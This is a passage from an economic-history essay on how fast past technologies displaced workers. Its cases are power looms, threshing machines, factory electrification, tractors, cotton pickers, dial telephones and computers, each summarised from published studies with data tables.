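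Weavers would leave only when they could earn more elsewhere, and those with few alternatives would stay longest. So their numbers could stay high while their incomes collapsed. The power loom may not have caused all of the fall in pay, since the golden age also attracted new weavers, who then competed for work.

An official enquiry into the weavers' distress around 1840 found something close to this pattern. Cotton manufacturers had adopted the power loom more widely than other textile manufacturers, yet *The Industrial Revolution* reports contemporaries as saying that comparatively few handlooms had gone out of use. The cotton trade had grown so much that there was still work for both. By then the weavers were so badly off that a commissioner thought the best way to help them was to get them into other industries.

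The remark about handlooms was an impression of one moment, not a count, so it can't show how many weavers had already left or how many young people had avoided the trade. No census before 1841 can settle this either, so any decade-by-decade series of weavers' numbers for these years is a reconstruction. The evidence that the trade became impoverished is firmer than the evidence on exactly when it shrank.

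### Engels' pause

Pay also lagged behind output in the economy as a whole. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that in the first half of the nineteenth century, output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. Allen named this period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. After the middle of the century, wages grew in line with output per worker.

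On the estimates behind this account, the pause in real wage growth lasted about three decades if it includes only the years without growth, and up to six if it also includes the years when wages grew more slowly than output per worker. In these estimates, real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830, while output per worker rose by 0.63 percent a year. Over the next thirty years, wages grew by 0.86 percent a year and output per worker by 1.12 percent. Some historians date the start of the pause to as early as about 1650.

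Nicholas Crafts found a much smaller gap between growth in wages and growth in output per worker. By his figures, which ITIF (2020) summarises, wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16 percent. Some of the difference from Allen's account comes from the choice of dates, because wages had been growing before 1800. The growth rates behind Allen's account also give a 12 percent rise in wages over the same fifty years, but a rise of about 23 percent in output per worker, so the two sides disagree over this period mainly about how fast output grew.

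Economists also disagree about who gained. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, adjusts wages in two ways, first for the prices of what workers bought and then for the prices of what they produced. The first measure grew more slowly than output per worker, but the second roughly kept up, so labour's share of national income changed little. On this view, many workers fell behind because the things they bought became relatively expensive, rather than because employers took a much larger share of what workers produced.

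Neither wage series shows what happened to people who lost their work. If a weaver's pay rose slightly while his wife lost her spinning work, the wage figures would show an improvement even if the household had become poorer. For this reason, Schneider's working paper argues that estimates of living standards during industrialisation have to include unemployment.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

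Farm labourers lost work more suddenly. Before machines, threshing (separating grain from its husks) provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) cites a landowner near Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns and no threshing machines, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, so three people could have done the work of those fifteen. Farmers often gave the machine jobs to women and boys.

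Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers adopted them slowly until about 1810. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began attacking the machines. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. They were known as the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. These machines predate the steam-powered threshers discussed in the first section and the tractors discussed in the next.

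To test whether the machines had caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth searched farm advertisements and agricultural surveys for mentions of threshers in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one. Since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, they also compared parishes with different soil. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in the early 1830s, but had not been more prone to unrest before then.

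The soil comparison suggests that each additional machine led to more than six riots, while the simpler comparison suggests about 0.4. The larger number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The estimates probably differ partly because the advertisements missed most of the machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had an advertisement for one. The study is therefore better evidence that the machines contributed to the riots than of how many riots each one caused.

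Caprettini and Voth's unemployment figures show that the damage was seasonal. They report winter unemployment of 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but their average for winter unemployment is 12.8 percent, so these numbers probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. Summer unemployment was about the same with or without machines, so an annual average would have hidden part of the loss.

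The consequences also depended on what other work was nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily leave for other jobs, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the more distant half. This comparison does not use the soil test and could reflect other differences between the two groups.

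## Electric motors, tractors and cotton pickers

The best-known example of slow adoption is the electric motor. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and at least one American factory was probably running machinery on it a year later. Yet History News Network points out that an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* used this delay to help explain why measured productivity was growing slowly in the late 1980s even though computers were improving quickly.

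### Why factories took four decades to electrify

A nineteenth-century factory usually ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

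At first, manufacturers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance away, but nothing changed on the factory floor. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor, which they could switch off when the group was idle. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of those costs.

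The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could install travelling cranes and better lighting, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

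Switching to electric drive took more than buying motors. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machines to run on belts. Many small firms had no affordable source of electricity until the utilities expanded in the 1910s. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive was easier to introduce in a new plant than in an old one. A shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shaft until 1962.

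The table shows electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery, along with hours worked and output per hour in American manufacturing. The figures are Devine's, with the last two columns rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of capacity | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 139 | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 174 | 128 |
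| 1929 | 78% | 165 | 220 |

Electric motors' share of capacity passed 50 percent shortly before 1919, a little earlier than the date Deming uses and almost four decades after the first power stations opened. If adoption followed a logistic curve, the rise from 25 to 78 percent in twenty years implies that going from 10 to 90 percent took about 37 years. That is close to the slower of the two illustrations in the first section.

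Productivity changed much more suddenly. Output per hour rose by 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. Devine attributes part of the jump to unit drive, which became the most common method in that decade. But hours worked fell by only 5 percent in the 1920s, because output grew by 64 percent. The motor mostly replaced another source of power, so its history is better evidence on how long adoption takes than on how quickly workers lose their jobs.

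### The J-curve and adoption lags

Reorganising a factory is an investment, but official statistics largely miss it. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and the owner takes 10 of them off production for a year to work out a new layout. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls too, although those 10 workers are producing something valuable. If output later rises to 120, the statistics include the full gain but not the investment behind it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this fall and rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. An innovation can therefore seem to hurt productivity growth at first, as the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes.

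American factories went through a delay, but output per hour never fell from one decade to the next. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 before recovering. That decline was already under way in the 1880s, when factories had hardly any electric motors, so electrification can't explain all of it.

The J-curve describes productivity, and employment need not follow the same path. But a firm that is building a new system while still running the old one may need all its workers, or even extra ones, until the new system is ready. Employment could therefore go a long time without falling and then fall quickly.

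The best-known estimate of adoption lags across countries, by Comin and Hobijn (2010), measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. The lag averaged about 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. A technology that arrives early may still spread slowly.

Estimates of how long a technology takes to spread vary widely. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite one study in which 21 innovations took 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption, and another in which most of 265 innovations took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while hybrid maize took between 4 and 12.

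### Why farmers waited to buy tractors

Tractors are another standard example of slow adoption, but how slow depends on the measure. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives both the share of American farms that had a tractor and tractors' share of draft power, the combined pulling power of tractors and work animals.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of draft power |
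|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (power) | 72.3% | 97% |

The second share is higher mainly because larger farms bought tractors first. New investment shifted even faster. By the mid-1920s, when only about 7 percent of farms had a tractor, horses and mules made up 15 to 30 percent of the power capacity that farmers added each year, and their share rose above that range only in the worst years of the Depression. Breeders had already cut back, and in six important breeding states the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys) was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier.

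Farmers meanwhile kept working the animals they had, whose average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. The number of animals fell slowly because horses live a long time. Similarly, the number of people in an occupation can fall slowly even when hiring drops sharply.

Many economists have attributed the long delay to frictions, which are obstacles such as scarce credit or poor information that stop people from making a profitable purchase. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Sally Clarke's estimate that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. They argue instead that most farmers were right to wait, because early tractors were poor and farm labour was cheap.

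A simplified version of their argument compares the costs of working one acre. Let *d* be the extra cost of using a tractor instead of horses, leaving out labour, let *h* be the hours of labour the tractor saves, and let *w* be the hourly wage. The tractor pays when

*w* × *h* > *d*

If a tractor costs $1 more per acre and saves four hours of labor, for example, it pays only when the wage is above 25 cents an hour. If a better tractor cuts the extra cost to 60 cents, the threshold falls to 15 cents. Adoption can therefore speed up because wages rise or because the machine improves.

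Tractors improved and farm wages rose, but both changes came late. Early petrol tractors could plough, but they couldn't cultivate a field of growing crops until the McCormick-Deering Farmall appeared in 1924. Using the prices and features of nearly every model sold from 1919 to 1955, Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

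To test whether these changes were enough to explain the delay, they modelled a farm that chooses the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. The farm can rent whatever it needs, so it faces no credit problems and never has to buy a whole tractor for a small field. They used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 and their own estimates of tractor quality. The predicted number of tractors followed the real one closely, including the slow start and the later acceleration. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they held quality at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940.

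Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to fit the value of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so a close match at those two dates is expected. They also averaged prices over five years, which they admit partly makes up for leaving out adjustment costs. The model also fits the path between the two dates, which is a better test. This means that frictions aren't needed to explain the delay, although some farmers may still have faced them. Olmstead and Rhode, for instance, think that smaller farms had more trouble getting credit.

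The two studies also disagree about whether falling horse prices slowed the adoption of tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that as tractors spread, horses and their feed became cheaper, which gave other farmers a reason to keep using them. In the part of the South that includes Mississippi and Alabama, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925, when barely 1 percent of farms there had a tractor. But in Manuelli and Seshadri's model, keeping horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes tractor adoption, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

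If Manuelli and Seshadri are right that tractors took decades to spread because they improved gradually and wages rose late, a technology that improves quickly could spread quickly. Allis-Chalmers, for example, introduced rubber tyres on its new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had them. But farmers did not have to reorganise their farms to use rubber tyres. Factory owners had to wait for better machine tools and cheaper power before adopting electric motors, which fits the same theory, but they also had to redesign their buildings, however much the motors improved.

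Once tractors spread, they replaced a great deal of labour. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 they saved at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equal to 1.7 million workers, or about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Much of the saving was time spent looking after horses. By these estimates, tractors cut the hours of farm work by roughly 1 percent a year between 1944 and 1959, a decline that attrition could easily have covered. Total hours fell by about 4 percent a year, faster than the number of workers, partly because combine harvesters, hay balers and other machines were also spreading.

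### The mechanical cotton picker

Cotton was one of the last major crops that Americans still harvested by hand. In 1938 the Scientific American article *Machines Pick Cotton, But—* predicted that farmers would adopt mechanical pickers very slowly and that there would be no "economic revolution". In 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pulled cotton from the plant with rotating barbed spindles.

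*Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) shows that early forecasts for the cotton picker were far too low. In 1947 International Harvester estimated the potential market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000 in the United States. A study for the Department of Agriculture estimated that machines could harvest 10 percent of the Arkansas crop by 1955, but they harvested 25 percent.

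Machines picked 10 percent of American cotton by 1951 and 90 percent about sixteen years later. By 1969 they harvested 96 percent, according to an International Harvester manager cited in Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*. Heinicke and Grove put the mean time from 10 to 90 percent at 41 years in the study of 265 innovations mentioned above, so the cotton picker spread quickly by historical standards. The table's last column gives the average yearly rate at which the hand-picked share must have fallen to go from 90 to 10 percent in the time shown.

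| Region | Machines pass 10% | Years from 10% to 90% | Yearly fall in hand-picked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (Arizona, California, New Mexico) | 1951 | 11 | 18% |
| Delta (Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri) | 1953 | 14 | 15% |
| Southeast (Alabama, Georgia, the Carolinas) | 1960 | 9 | 22% |
| United States | 1951 | 16 | 13% |

The national rate matches the first section's illustration of an abrupt decline. It is lower than the rate in any of the three regions because the regions started at different times, so national figures made the change look slower than it was. Every rate in the table is above even the first section's generous estimate of attrition, 11 percent a year.

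A falling share of the harvest doesn't always mean less work for hand pickers, though. In the West, they kept their work until 1953, because cotton production was growing and machines harvested only the additional crop. In the South, the federal government's Soil Bank programme reduced cotton planting from 1956 to 1958, so pickers lost work to smaller harvests as well as to machines. Heinicke and Grove date most of the displacement there to a burst after 1959.

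Rising yields help explain why the Southeast adopted the mechanical picker late but then quickly. Much of the cost of a picker is fixed, so a heavier crop spreads it over more cotton. The average American yield rose by 74 percent between the late 1940s and the early 1960s. If the cost of machine picking per acre had stayed the same, the cost per pound would have fallen by 43 percent. South Carolina's yields did not reach Louisiana's early-1950s level until the late 1950s, just before South Carolina's farmers began to adopt the machine.

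By then, others had made many of the complementary investments. Congress had funded research in 1946 to adapt cotton plants and farming methods to the machines. Gins, which separate the fibre from the seed, could handle the dirtier, damper cotton that machines picked, and government research stations had worked out which methods worked best locally. Late adopters could buy a proven system, whereas the first factories to electrify had to invent much of theirs. Mechanical picking in the Southeast went from 10 to 90 percent in about a quarter of the time that electric motors took in factories.

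Machine picking could also end jobs that involved much more than picking. Olmstead and Rhode note that a cotton farmer who used a tractor and let workers go before the harvest risked having nobody to pick the crop. This gave farmers a reason to keep workers whose other tasks a tractor could already do, until a machine could pick the cotton too. In the humid South, farmers still needed people to clear weeds until better methods arrived in the 1960s, which may be another reason the displacement came late and all at once.

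### Were workers pushed out or drawn away?

Historians and economists disagree about whether the machines drove workers off the land or farmers bought machines because workers were leaving. Many people left before the machines arrived. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that the South's rural Black population fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950, when wartime factories were recruiting and machines still picked very little cotton.

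Farmers' behaviour also suggests that labour was scarce. Jerome (2020) found that landowners in the Mississippi Delta pursued mechanisation after the departure of Black farm workers raised labour costs. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that workers left the Delta before the machines arrived, and that the machines allowed cotton growing to continue. The conference paper *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'* reports that planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas believed they were short of labour, so they brought in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964.

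Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, used a statistical model of the market for cotton pickers to explain the decline in hand picking. They estimated that higher wages outside farming caused 79 percent of it and cheaper machine harvesting caused 21 percent. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using newly reconstructed data for twelve states from 1949 to 1964, they found that a fall in farmers' demand for pickers mattered more than a fall in the supply of workers. Machines explain only part of that fall in demand, because lower cotton prices and government farm programmes also contributed.

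Pickers' pay can help distinguish the explanations. Farmers should have had to raise pay if workers were leaving for better jobs faster than machines were replacing them, whereas pay should have fallen if machines were reducing the need for pickers faster than people left. Heinicke and Grove found that inflation-adjusted picking wages drifted down in most cotton states between 1949 and 1964. The exceptions were Arizona, Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, but the three southeastern states adopted the machine so late that the data cover only the beginning of mechanization there.

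This favours the view that machines pushed workers out after 1949, although the arrival of Mexican workers could also have held wages down. It is also compatible with the evidence that workers left willingly in the 1940s. Heinicke and Grove suggest that wartime wage increases may have encouraged the development of the mechanical cotton picker, which then reduced the demand for pickers faster than people were leaving. Handloom weaving had followed a similar course, as high pay in the 1790s made the first crude power looms worth using.

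For pickers who stayed, nearly all the work disappeared in much less than a working life. In South Carolina, the share of the harvest picked by machine passed 10 percent in 1961 and 90 percent eight years later.

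## Telephone operators in American cities

American telephone companies could replace most of a town's operators with dial telephones in a few minutes, but they took almost sixty years to do it across the country. This makes telephone operation an unusually clean test of how abrupt a slow national change can be for the people it affects. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found the dates on which hundreds of towns switched to dial and used them to measure what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

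### The job

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. Employers looked for well-educated young women with sharp eyesight and a pleasant voice. Former operators remembered the job as tiring but better paid than alternatives such as factory work. Few stayed long. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, according to internal memos at AT&T, which ran most of the American network through regional companies.

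By the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators. In 1920 operators made up about 2 percent of all working women and 4 percent of working white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, many more women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators between 1910 and 1940.

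### Minutes in a town, decades in the country

A telephone company typically spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service by installing automatic equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. Technicians then disconnected the old switchboards and connected the lines to the new equipment, an event known as a cutover. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but AT&T's engineers expected to need up to 80 percent fewer of them in large cities.

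Similar towns cut over at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in December 1924, while Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

The table compares the spread of dial service in AT&T's network with census counts of operators. The column for young women covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in the telephone industry.

| Year | AT&T telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | Young women among them | Operators in other industries |
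|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | none | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| 1920 | very few | 135,000 | 92,000 | 6,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |

If dial service followed a logistic curve, its rise from 32 to 60 percent in ten years implies that it took about 38 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, close to the slower illustration in the first section. In the 1920s the network expanded so quickly that the number of operators grew by 35 percent even as a third of AT&T's telephones switched to dial. In the 1930s the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by less than 2 percent a year. The total including operators of private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms fell by only 5 percent over the decade.

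These totals don't show how sharply jobs for young women fell. The number of young women in the telephone industry dropped by about 61 percent in the 1930s, or 9 percent a year, while the number of other operators, mostly older women, rose by almost half. The Depression probably contributed to this shift, since a company's workforce soon gets older when it hires few new people.

The number of operators nationwide fell much later. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online history of engineering, puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, three decades after the company's first dial telephones. Conversable Economist's *telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) reports that telephone companies employed 342,000 operators in 1950 and about 40,000 in 1984, an average decline of 6 percent a year.

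### Comparing towns with and without a cutover

To isolate the effect of a cutover, Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in two sets of towns:

effect = (change in towns with a cutover) − (change over the same years in towns without one)

If operators fell from 4 to 2 percent of young women's jobs in towns that switched, and rose from 4 to 4.5 percent in towns that didn't, the estimated effect would be −2.5 percentage points. The full calculation also allows each age group its own national trend, which can differ between large and small towns.

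The main sample is 2,845 towns and cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had their first cutover by 1940. It excludes larger cities because they converted one exchange at a time and so had no single cutover date. AT&T never kept a full list of dates, but local newspapers nearly always reported a cutover because readers had to know when to start dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find the dates.

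The comparison would mislead if AT&T had automated mainly where jobs for young women were already plentiful, because displaced operators would then have found work unusually easily. Several checks suggest it didn't. Population explained far more of the variation in cutovers than any other characteristic of a town. Young women's employment had followed similar trends in both sets of towns before the cutovers, and the results did not change after adjusting for the growth predicted by each town's mix of industries. Managers at some two dozen regional companies decided when to automate, so the exact timing was also partly haphazard.

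The towns with cutovers, however, were richer than those without, and telephone work had been taking a growing share of young women's jobs there. That growth would tend to hide a fall in operator jobs, so it can't explain the fall that followed.

### The young women who came later

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, and the jobs did not return. Yet the share of young women in these towns who were working barely changed, with an estimated difference of +0.03 percentage points.

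That estimate is less precise than it looks. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.66 percent of all young women in these towns, including those not working. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in employment runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points, so the data can't quite exclude the possibility that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The evidence that other occupations grew makes this unlikely.

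The table shows how cutovers changed the share of working young women in three occupations, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in the typical pay of the occupations they held.

| Age | Operators | Typists and secretaries | Restaurant workers | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −1.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 | −1.9% |
| 21–25 | −1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2% |

Women in their early twenties mostly moved into office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while teenagers more often took lower-paid jobs serving food. The fall in typical pay looks small because it is an average over all working women in the age group, most of whom would never have been operators.

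Dial service itself created few of the new office jobs. Telephone companies often raised their rates after a cutover, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed a typist or secretary before, as when a doctor's office hired its first stenographer. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Restaurant work shows no similar spread into new industries.

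Another possible explanation is that wages fell until employers were willing to hire the extra women. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this, but the census had no question about wages until 1940, and their estimates can't rule out a wage change of 10 percent in either direction. They also found no evidence that young white women pushed other groups out of office or restaurant jobs.

The recovery depended on the local economy. In cities where the early Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after a cutover. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also seem to have created less new work for women. The women in the study had better alternatives than many others. Office work was expanding rapidly and employers favoured young white women for it, while AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The daughters of English hand spinners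 had no comparable source of new jobs.

### The women who already had the job

Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individual women from one census to the next to find out what happened to incumbent operators. This is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach census records to their relatives' pages. Descendants who know a woman's maiden and married names can link records that a computer would fail to match.

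The researchers traced about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these operators with working women from the same neighbourhoods who were of similar age and had the same marital status, race and national origin, among other characteristics. As in the comparison of towns, they tested whether the gap between the two groups changed more in towns with a cutover than in towns without one.

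Operators in towns with a cutover to mechanical switching were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the next census, which reduced their chance of staying in the job, relative to their neighbours, by about a third. Few found other jobs at the telephone company or moved to a private switchboard.

Among women who were already over 25, a cutover lowered the chance of having any paid work at the next census by about 7 percentage points. The estimated fall for younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, a cutover made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 percentage points more likely and lowered the typical pay of their occupations by about 5 percent. Both figures use the median pay of each occupation, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation.

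The high turnover makes these losses surprising. If 40 percent of operators left every year and a company hired only temporary replacements during three years of preparation, just 22 percent of the original staff would remain at the cutover. That is roughly the share AT&T expected to keep in a large city, so attrition could in principle have covered nearly the whole reduction. But turnover was uneven, so a high average rate offered little protection to operators who intended to stay. In towns without a cutover, operators over 25 were about 40 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as operators ten years later, compared with 17 points for teenagers.

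A survey by the federal Women's Bureau followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, which leaves about a third with neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

The census can't show such short-term losses because it was taken only once every ten years. Many women in this period left paid work when they married, and only 41 percent of the women in the linked sample, operators and neighbours together, were working at the later census. A woman who lost her job in 1925 and married in 1927 looks the same in the 1930 census as one who worked until her wedding. Some operators had also left before their town's cutover, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect on those still at the switchboard.

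Errors in linking are another concern. Feigenbaum and Gross could follow only about one operator in six, and they relied on amateur genealogists to identify the right person. Women with no children have no descendants to build their family tree, so the sample may include too few lifelong career operators, who had the most to lose. Feigenbaum and Gross used information from the first census to give more weight to the kinds of women who were underrepresented. They also found that a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being linked, and that the results were similar for women whose marital status stayed the same. These checks make it unlikely that faulty links created the effect, although such links may have made the estimate of its size less accurate.

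When an occupation shrinks through unfilled vacancies, the decline can spare incumbents and harm entrants, as the first section described. Nearly the opposite happened in telephone operation. Entrants lost a common first job but could choose another before they had invested in telephone work. Older incumbents had skills and seniority that were worth little to other employers.

### Why one company needed most of a century

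AT&T began using automatic switching thirty years after it was invented. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay from 1889, when Almon Strowger invented the first system, to 1978, when AT&T closed its last manual exchange.

AT&T's small competitors, which served mainly small towns and rural areas, adopted automatic equipment first. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, notes that this was unusual because large firms tend to lead. The equipment appealed to small exchanges partly because they could offer service at night without paying an operator to stay up for a handful of calls. AT&T tested it from the early 1900s but found it no cheaper or better than its operators, and began recommending it for large cities only in 1917.

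Replacing operators was difficult partly because they did much more than connect calls. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the operator who answered a caller also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Operators looked up numbers, handled emergencies, set up long-distance connections and helped when something went wrong. A company that removed them from local calls had to find another way to do all of this.

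Even telephone numbers had to change. In large cities, callers had asked for an exchange by name and then given four digits, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. The company also had to rewire its exchanges, teach the public to dial and persuade regulators to approve new rates.

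Feigenbaum and Gross express the problem in a simple model. Let *s* be the saving from giving one task to a machine, and let *m* be the extra cost when two connected tasks, such as switching and billing, use incompatible methods. For each task connected to switching, the savings are

automating switching alone: *s* − *m*

automating both tasks: 2*s*

If a machine saves 5 cents per task and a mismatch between an automated task and a connected manual one costs 8 cents, automating switching alone raises costs by 3 cents. Automating both tasks saves 10 cents, but the company has to pay to convert every connected task. It may therefore automate nothing for years and then convert everything at once. The model makes this argument precise but does not test it. Staffing records offer some support, since telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers after a cutover, which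 suggests they were reorganising the work as well as cutting operators.

These obstacles help explain the delay before 1919. The next sixty years had more to do with the size of towns. A network with *N* subscribers has

*N* × (*N* − 1) / 2

possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. In a large city a call might pass through several operators, who had to know many exchanges and reach more positions on the board. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rose in line with the number of possible connections, so that a town with ten times as many subscribers would save a hundred times as much by automating.

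That is probably too steep, because operators only had to connect the calls people made. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had automated anything. Still, the order in which cities switched fits the general argument. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7 percent of the smaller ones. As the equipment improved and towns grew, automation became worthwhile in smaller and smaller places. The last to switch was Santa Catalina Island in California, with about 2,000 residents.

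AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly might also have slowed automation. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators let the company charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. They add that replacing manual exchanges also took decades under different regulations, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have made the change faster.

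## Computers and routine work since 1980

Computers brought automation into offices as well as factories. Routine work, such as adding up accounts, follows explicit rules closely enough for a conventional computer program or machine to carry it out. By the census measures described earlier, the mix of American occupations changed unusually little in the computer era, which seems to support the gradual view.

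Two groups of studies complicate that reading. One suggests that employers wanted workers with new skills early on, but that the mix of jobs changed slowly because few existing workers had them. The other suggests that routine jobs disappeared mostly in recessions, so a decline that looks smooth over decades came in bursts.

### Wages rose before employment

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared two periods in which new technology raised the demand for certain occupations. The first was after 1900, when American manufacturers adopted electricity and assembly lines, and the second was after 1980, when employers adopted information and communication technology (ICT).

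For each occupation, the researchers calculated how heavily its workers' industries relied on the new technology. For the earlier period, they used the share of the occupation's workers who were in manufacturing in 1900, so millwrights and toolmakers scored high. For the later period, they used the share of costs that the workers' industries spent on ICT. The paper calls this score "exposure", but "intensity" is a less confusing name because, unlike with the AI exposure scores in the first section, a high score here marks an occupation that the technology was expected to help.

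They then estimated, for each later census,

growth in an occupation's employment since the starting year = *β* × intensity + growth common to all occupations + an unexplained remainder

Intensity is measured in standard deviations, so *β* is the extra growth in an occupation whose score was one standard deviation higher. The samples cover 201 occupations from 1900 to 1940 and 310 from 1980 to 2019. Both include only men aged 16 to 64, and larger occupations get more weight.

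The table gives *β* in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm of employment.

| Technology | All men, after 20 years | All men, after 40 years | Aged 16–29, after 40 years | Aged 30–64, after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, from 1900 | 0.153 | 0.190 | 0.205 | 0.169 |
| ICT, from 1980 | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0.141 | 0.062 |

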